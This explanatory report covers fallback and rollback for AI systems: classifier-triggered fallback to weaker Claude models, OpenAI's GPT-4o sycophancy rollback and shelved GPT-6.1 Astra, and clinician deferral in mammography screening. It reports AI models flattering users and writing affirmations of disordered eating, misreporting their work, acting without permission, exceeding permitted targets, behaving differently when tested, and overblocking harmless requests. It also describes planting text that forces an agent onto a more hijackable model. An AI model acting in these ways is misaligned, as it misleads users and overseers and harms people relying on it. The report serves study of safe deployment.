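Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and Anthropic wanted to give the people making harmless requests something better than a refusal. Its routing software therefore sends most blocked requests to an older, less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic calls a reply from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than an outright refusal.

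### One request through the system

If a security consultant asks Fable 5 to run a penetration test on a client's server, Fable 5 doesn't answer, even if the client has given permission, because penetration testing is one of the tasks a classifier blocks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

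Anthropic's own apps then rerun the request on an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

Companies that build products on Claude through its API, the interface their software uses to call the model, have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, their software receives a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Companies setting up the fallback can let Anthropic choose the model for each category, or name up to three models for the system to try in order.

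Sending the same request to Fable 5 again usually fails because the blocked text is still in the conversation and triggers the classifier again (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The consultant's later questions would fail for the same reason. Anthropic therefore sends later turns straight to Opus for about an hour after Opus has answered, a practice it calls sticky routing. Anthropic stores the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation, but not the conversation itself.

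Sticky routing avoids the cost of attempts that would probably fail, but it also sends harmless follow-up questions to the weaker model. If the consultant next asks for help with an invoice, Opus answers that too. In the apps, the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. In a reply reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, one user complained of having to stop the response, switch back to Fable and try again. Trying again may not work unless the user also edits the message that caused the block.

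### A block in the middle of an answer

A request can look harmless until part of the answer is written, so the classifiers can also stop Fable 5 partway through a reply. What happens next depends on whether the developer's software is streaming, or showing the text as the model writes it.

With streaming, the text already on the screen stays, the software marks where the switch happened, and Opus continues from that point. Opus receives the visible text but not Fable 5's private reasoning. Without streaming, Anthropic leaves out Fable 5's partial answer, and Opus starts over without seeing it.

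Streaming is more convenient for an honest user, who doesn't lose half an answer. It is also a little riskier, because the weaker model starts with work done by the stronger one. If Fable 5 had already written the difficult first steps of a plan, Opus might be able to complete the rest, even if it could not have worked out those steps itself. The non-streaming version avoids this risk.

The block may also interrupt an agent's command to another piece of software. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to drop any unfinished command before continuing.

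### Keeping track of which model answered

Each API response names the model that wrote the final answer and lists every attempt, including those the classifier blocked. If a switch happened during that turn, the response also contains a marker at that point. Later turns that go straight to Opus have no marker because nothing was blocked. If the classifier blocks the fifth turn of a 20-turn conversation and sticky routing lasts to the end, Opus writes 16 replies but only one has a marker. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend checking the list of attempts.

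Mistaking one model's answers for another's can distort comparisons between them. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that an outside benchmarking company found the model itself unchanged. The classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so some of the work that users attributed to Fable 5 came from Opus. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, now records both the model a tester requested and the model that answered.

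A company's customers don't see these records unless the company shows them. Someone using a legal or medical product built on Fable 5 could receive an unlabeled answer from Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had told the company about the switch.

### When the fallback itself fails

If the second model is overloaded or the company has used up its allowance, the user gets the original refusal, so an attacker can't get a dangerous answer out of Fable 5 by overloading Opus. But honest users lose the fallback too. Anthropic advises companies to reserve enough capacity on the second model for the number of refusals they expect. That number could jump without warning if Anthropic retrained a classifier and it flagged more requests.

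The fallback also covers only classifier blocks. If Fable 5 is overloaded or breaks down, the company's software gets an error and the request isn't sent to Opus. A company that had set up this fallback would still have needed a separate plan for the June suspension.

Other failures come from the company's own code. The API has no account-wide switch for the fallback, so every request has to include the setting. A retry button often builds its own request, and if the programmer leaves out the setting, the customer who presses the button gets another refusal. The same can happen with a sub-agent, which the main agent starts to do part of a job. Even when every agent has the setting, only the blocked one moves to Opus, so different models may write different parts of the same project.

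These failures are easy to miss because a refusal comes back with the web's standard code for success. A dashboard that counts errors will show nothing wrong while customers receive empty replies. Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the numbers diverge. A company that does this needs to leave out sticky turns, because each one adds a fallback answer without a new refusal and could hide a case where a customer got no answer.

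### Is the weaker model a safe destination?

The argument for sending a dangerous request to a weaker model is that the danger depends on what the model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks. Attackers could also use Opus 4.8 directly, so the fallback gives them almost nothing new except any partial answer Fable 5 had already written.

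Sending blocked requests to a weaker model works only if that model is weak enough at the task. Opus 4.8 could still do harm in cybersecurity. Anthropic argued that Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was minor partly because Opus 4.8 could find the same software weaknesses. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and can also block the request, but its safeguards appear to be easier to get past. According to Anthropic's launch post, an outside partner found Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it tested, including Opus 4.8.

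The launch tests also provide little evidence about how the two models work together. Anthropic reported that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but it ran those tests in a mode that refused blocked requests outright. Ordinary users of the apps get an answer from Opus. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If that is right, a developer that improves only the main model's safeguards will soon see little benefit, because the remaining successful attacks run on the fallback model.

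Agents that read web pages may be especially exposed, because the classifiers check those pages too. An outsider might be able to switch an agent to the weaker model by planting text that triggers a block. Older models are often easier to hijack with hidden instructions. For example, Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack this way than Opus 5.

### Different destinations for different subjects

Anthropic now chooses which model receives a blocked request based on the request's subject. By August, it was sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 because, it says, Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Sending them to Opus 5 would often achieve little, because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

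| Model the user chose | Blocked cybersecurity requests | Blocked biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 by August, and Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the difference between the last two rows. Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, but not as good as Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry Anthropic most, so it has safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. Opus 5.5 is more capable, and Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

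A newer model from a supposedly weaker line can be too capable to receive blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 would be a poor choice to handle requests that were too dangerous for Fable 5.2, so Anthropic has to keep an older model running for them.

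For some blocked requests, no fallback model makes sense. Anthropic tries to stop competitors from copying its models through distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. At launch, Fable 5 passed suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. In its current developer documentation, Anthropic recommends no fallback for requests that try to extract a model's private reasoning, and Opus 5 and 5.5 block them outright.

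### Safeguards that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards worked differently for requests involving a narrow range of work on building advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods listed in the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model read it, change the model's internal signals with steering vectors to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or do a little extra training that adjusts only a few of the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

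Developers objected, and on 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. It apologised and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". It also corrected the system card, which now describes these safeguards as the same kind as the rest.

Anthropic defended hiding the safeguards by arguing that people can probe the ones they can see. An attacker who sees a block knows that the last wording failed and can keep changing it until the request gets through. A visible classifier therefore has to catch many variations, so it takes longer to build and produces more false positives than a hidden one, which can be narrower. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguards had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives, and warned that making them visible would mean more false positives for a while.

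This is an advantage, but hidden degradation does more harm to each person it wrongly affects. A programmer who gets a refusal can ask another model, while one who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or put faulty code into use. They also can't report the false positive, so Anthropic would have had trouble checking whether there were very few. Several developers who replied to the announcement complained that they could not trust their own tests of Fable 5 without knowing when Anthropic had interfered with the answers.

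The choice of subject also weakened the case for secrecy. Anthropic was already using visible blocks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attacker could do far more damage. In its current documentation, Anthropic justifies the language-model category partly by citing its terms, which restrict using Claude to develop competing models. That commercial interest is a poor reason to mislead a paying customer about the quality of an answer.

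With the visible fallback, users learn that a request was blocked and, on the API, usually which category it fell under, but not which words caused the block. An attacker can still work this out by trial and error, though Anthropic has made that more expensive. At launch, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any answer appeared. It now charges for them in biology, distillation and language-model development, to discourage large-scale probing of its safeguards.

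### How often requests fall back

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also a share of sessions rather than requests, and a session can contain many requests.

Users' experiences could also differ widely from the average. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist could expect to be sent to Opus most of the time, while a novelist might never see it. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger a block. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according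 to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Such a classifier is hard to build because helpful and harmful biology can look the same. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier is right to let those requests through, at least that share of the earlier biology fallbacks was unnecessary. Fable 5 now answers questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

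The 85% drop applies only to biology, so total fallbacks must have fallen by less. If biology had accounted for half of all fallbacks, for example, the total would have dropped by about 43%. The effect also varies between products, because people ask a coding tool fewer biology questions than they ask a general chat app.

Fable 5.2, released in November, brought a broader improvement. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early testing it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. These figures give a rough idea of what Fable 5.1 had been blocking. If nearly all its blocks were in those two subjects and a share $x$ of them were in cybersecurity, then

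$$0.60x + 0.40(1-x) = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.75$$

About three-quarters of the blocks would have been in cybersecurity. Most of the remaining false positives seem to be there too, since Anthropic charges for early blocks only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

False positives also measurably lower the model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any consistent gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

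Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The claim is plausible, because a better-trained classifier can reduce false positives without letting more dangerous requests through. But the fall in blocked requests can't confirm it, because a more lenient classifier would also block fewer.

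## GPT-4o: withdrawing a faulty update

Anthropic's fallback moves one conversation at a time to another model. If the main model has become worse, the developer has to replace it for everyone, and the quickest way is usually to roll back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or at risk.

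*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

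OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the candid answer scores higher as long as

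$$0.8(1-w) + 0.4w > 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w < 0.375$$

A change that gives the ratings a weight of 20% leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.58. A second change that adds another 20% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.66 to 0.64. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had said little more than that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

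### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

Staff who specialise in model behaviour also spent time talking to the new version. Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, as they were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company had been discussing that risk for some time. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas here the user was at risk.

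OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good metrics outweighed a few experts' unease. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so the trial partly tested whether that training had worked, and a model that had learned to please people would pass.

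### Would a larger trial have caught it?

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and then widens access in steps. This limits how many people a fault can reach. A larger early stage will contain more examples of a rare fault.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. A trial of one million conversations would contain about 100 such cases, and even 30,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the developer finds only the cases that its tests recognise. If there are $n$ conversations, a fault rate of $p$, and a test that recognises a share $s$ of the faults, then

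$$\text{cases found} = n\,p\,s$$

The developer finds 80 of the 100 if $s = 0.8$, but none if $s = 0$, however large the trial. Average ratings are no substitute, because even if all 100 users gave a thumbs-down, the share of conversations with a bad rating would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. People who enjoyed the flattery might well give a thumbs-up.

A poor test can also hide the problem. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a fault from 50 to 100 conversations per million, and the test wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations, or about 1,000 per million. In a million conversations from each version, the test would flag about 1,040 from the old version and 1,080 from the new one. Counts of that size typically differ by about 46 by chance, so the developer couldn't tell that the fault had doubled. With ten times as many conversations, the gap would be 400 and the typical chance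 difference about 146, so the increase would be much easier to detect. More data can therefore make up for a noisy test, but it doesn't help a developer who has no test for the fault.

OpenAI's problem in 2025 was that it had no test for flattery. The flattery was common enough for its testers to sense that something was wrong and for users to complain within days, so even a small trial must have contained many examples. The trial's measures probably counted some of them as successes.

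OpenAI later used a large sample to test for the behaviour it was worried about. According to OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted how often each model was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about five times in this sample, which is enough to investigate, provided the flagging system recognises it.

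### Five days in April

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

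OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had the previous version. Keeping a previous version ready means storing the model along with the prompts and software that worked with it, and having enough computing capacity to switch users over.

Releasing the update in stages gave OpenAI less protection. After the small trial, OpenAI released it to everyone in about a day and only then monitored it closely for two days. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of its weekly users, the update would have reached about 5 million people instead of 500 million. But there would have been far fewer complaints, and without a test for sycophancy the company might have missed them and continued the release.

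A rollback also needs a trigger, ideally one the developer sets in advance, such as a given rise in flagged conversations. Otherwise staff have to argue about whether a problem is serious while users are still exposed to it. OpenAI describes no such threshold for the April update. It also doesn't name the person who could order the rollback, writing only that "we" acted. Somebody needs that authority at all hours, since this fault became clear on a Sunday.

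Changing the system prompt was a sensible stopgap because it took effect much faster than replacing the model. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm, but gives no figures. Instructing a model to stop flattering people doesn't remove what it learned in training, and the model may not always follow the instruction. A hurried prompt change can also have side effects that nobody has had time to test for.

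### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old model does not help someone who has already acted on the new one's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions, and that it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A user who quit a job or broke off a friendship with ChatGPT's encouragement that weekend would have had to deal with the consequences alone. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions trying to contact people who received harmful replies.

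The restored model may still flatter a user who returns to a conversation that began under the faulty version, because its input includes the earlier flattering replies.

Withdrawing an update can also cause problems for businesses that have adapted their products to it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers moving to that model to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because it already gives shorter answers. If a company deleted that instruction and then had to return to GPT-6 Astra, which tends to give detailed replies, its product could suddenly become long-winded. OpenAI's developer interface also discards the model's stored reasoning when a conversation moves to an older version, so an agent halfway through a long job would have to continue without it. Companies therefore need to keep their old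 prompts and test them with the old model before they have to switch back.

### New conditions for release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as possible reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be minor.

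There is some evidence that OpenAI changed its practice. In October 2026 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a full safety report for an update to those two models.

OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. One simple test describes the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and checks whether the model tells both that they are right. This catches a model that changes its verdict to suit the user, but it may miss one that gradually feeds someone's fears over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted that it had overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The October report includes mental-health tests with simulated users and a section on cases that real users had flagged. Both are closer to the conditions in which the April harm occurred.

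Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. A model could learn to answer frankly when questions look like tests and still flatter its users, so developers also need to look for sycophancy in real conversations.

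### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault caught before release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes two problems found in internal tests. The model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

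Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The article doesn't identify the tests. OpenAI already had at least one relevant test, built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

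Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the fault, since a model that has learned to keep going may also do so when it should stop and ask. A test that measured only completed tasks would have shown the improvement but not the fault, much as the 2025 trial showed only that users were pleased.

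Because OpenAI held the model back, it had no bad advice to undo and no customers' products to move to another model. The decision was still inconvenient, because it came the day before the company's annual developer conference. It fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to block releases over bad behaviour, but it was easier than the decision in April 2025 because this time the tests had measured the fault. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a major model because a few experts felt uneasy about it.

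The fault did not stop OpenAI from releasing the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model stays within its task and discloses its limitations more reliably than GPT-5.6 Terra.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a replacement for the shelved model, followed on 17 November, nearly two months after the decision. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. To judge which, outsiders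 would need both models' scores on the same test and the score at which OpenAI blocks a release.

### Is the old version safe?

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also had the problem. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* points to a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the April update made an existing pattern much worse. Restoring the old version was still the right choice because it was less harmful, but this only returned the risk to its earlier level.

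It can also be hard to tell which version is safer. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its permitted targets on OpenAI's test. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in a simulation that it was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. If OpenAI had needed to withdraw GPT-6 Astra, it would have had conflicting evidence about whether to go back to Sol.

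An old version also lacks any repairs made since. If an update fixes a jailbreak, rolling it back makes the jailbreak work again, and by then more attackers may know about it. Developers should therefore run their newest tests on the reserve version as well as the one they are about to release. If a repair is in a separate filter, they can often keep the filter and roll back only the model. If the repair came from retraining the model, they may have to choose between the old fault and the new one, or switch off the affected feature until they have a version with neither.

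## Breast screening: a model that passes cases to a clinician

OpenAI replaced its withdrawn update with another model. A hospital can fall back on people instead, because clinicians did the job before the model was introduced. Breast screening is a natural place to try this. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, there are too few radiologists, and they read hundreds of breast X-rays (mammograms) a week, most of which show no signs of cancer. A model could decide the easy cases and defer the rest to a clinician, but someone has to work out which cases are easy.

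### Chow's rule

When the penalties for wrong answers and deferrals are known, a model can decide whether to defer using a rule named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for a deferral. If the model has a probability $p$ of being wrong about a case, the average penalty for letting it decide is $p$, so deferring is better when $p > d$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the same rule in terms of confidence: the model should defer if its probability for its most likely answer is $1-d$ or less.

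If $d = 0.1$, ten deferrals are as bad as one error. If the model is 97%, 92% and 80% sure on three mammograms, its chances of error are 3%, 8% and 20%, so it should defer only the third. The expected loss is then 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.21, compared with 0.31 if the model decided all three and 0.30 if it deferred them all.

This version treats all errors alike, but missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman for more tests. If a model gives a scan a 92% chance of being normal, the chance of cancer is still 8%, and no screening programme would clear a woman at that risk. The rule still works if each error has its own penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a missed cancer, 0.05 for a false alarm and 0.002 for a deferral, the model may clear a scan alone only when the chance of cancer is below 0.2%. It may recall a woman alone only when the chance that she is healthy is below 4%.

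### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) writes them as

$$\phi = P[s(X)=1], \qquad R = E[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid s(X)=1]$$

where $s(X)$ is 1 if the model decides case $X$ and 0 if it defers, and $\ell$ is the loss from answering $f(X)$ when the truth is $Y$. For the three mammograms, with every error costing 1:

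| Cost of a deferral | Cases the model decides | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All three | 100% | 10.3% |
| 0.10 | The 97% and 92% cases | 67% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | The 97% case | 33% | 3.0% |

Lowering coverage reduces risk, but with diminishing returns, a pattern that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces to Chow. Deferring the least certain scan reduces the expected number of model errors by 0.20, while deferring the next least certain reduces it by only 0.08.

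Selective risk also excludes errors on the deferred cases. If the clinician has a 5% chance of getting the third mammogram wrong, the error rate across all three is 5.3%. The rate rises to 13.7% if the clinician finds that scan at least as hard as the model does and has a 30% chance of error, in which case the hospital would have done better to let the model decide all three.

### When confidence misleads

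Chow's rule also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 92% of the cases where it is 92% sure. If it is right on only 85% of those cases, its real chance of error on the second mammogram is 15%, so it should defer, but it will decide the case anyway. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the model's probability estimates are far off.

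Small errors in confidence matter only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't change the decision once it is clearly above the threshold. A model that reports 97% when the true figure is 94% still makes the right choice at $d = 0.1$.

A software update can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model that scores scans on a scale up to 10. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave a 10 to 93.5%. If a clinic sends only scans scored 10 to a second reader, installing the update could change whose scans get a second reading.

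### CoDoC

A good deferral rule has to compare the model with the clinician on the same kind of case. A team mostly from Google and DeepMind built CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which learns this comparison from past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

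For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It doesn't need the X-ray or access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it isn't allowed to modify.

Suppose the model calls a scan normal. Passing it to a clinician changes the result only if the clinician would recall the woman, which is good if she has cancer and bad if she doesn't. Let $\lambda$ be the weight the hospital puts on catching cancers and $1-\lambda$ the weight on avoiding false alarms. Deferring at score $z$ is worthwhile when

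$$\lambda\,P(z,\ \text{recall} \mid \text{cancer}) > (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\ \text{recall} \mid \text{no cancer})$$

Each $P$ is the share of women, with or without cancer, who got that score and whom the clinician recalled. A mirror-image condition applies when the model would recall someone. Few screened women have cancer, so the counts at any one score are tiny, and a few unusual cases could move the thresholds. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference where data were plentiful, but it helped at a New York hospital network where the team had only 26 cancers to learn from.

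The main test used the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle the case. The table gives sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and then specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared), with CoDoC set to reduce false alarms:

| Test | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
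|---|---|---|---|
| England, double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US community centre, one reader | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| New York, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

For the English women, these rates mean about 200 fewer false positives than double reading and almost the same number of missed cancers (about 131 instead of 134). Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% drop in false positives, but their reported specificities imply about 20%. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so the model must have decided roughly two-thirds of cases alone.

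When CoDoC was set to catch more cancers instead, sensitivity rose to 71.0% and specificity fell to 95.1%, or about 14 fewer missed cancers and 250 more false alarms. The team counts this as better sensitivity with "non-inferior" specificity, but its test for non-inferiority allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, or nearly 1,300 extra false alarms in a group this size. The New York result also calls for caution because its test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one case changes sensitivity by about three percentage points.

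Deferral doesn't always help. The team also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them but didn't usefully improve the two best. To check whether a cleverer rule would help, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test answers and use up to ten bands of scores. Even then it hardly improved on those two systems, so their scores must contain little information about when a radiologist would do better.

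All these tests were retrospective. The clinicians had given their opinions years earlier, without knowing that a model would later choose which of them to use. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. A radiologist who knows that the model has referred every scan they see may read the scans more suspiciously, and old records can't show how much this would change the results.

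### Trials with real patients

The best prospective evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

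There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI would be no more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload.

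MASAI tested a cautious form of deferral, because a radiologist still read every scan. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the triage.

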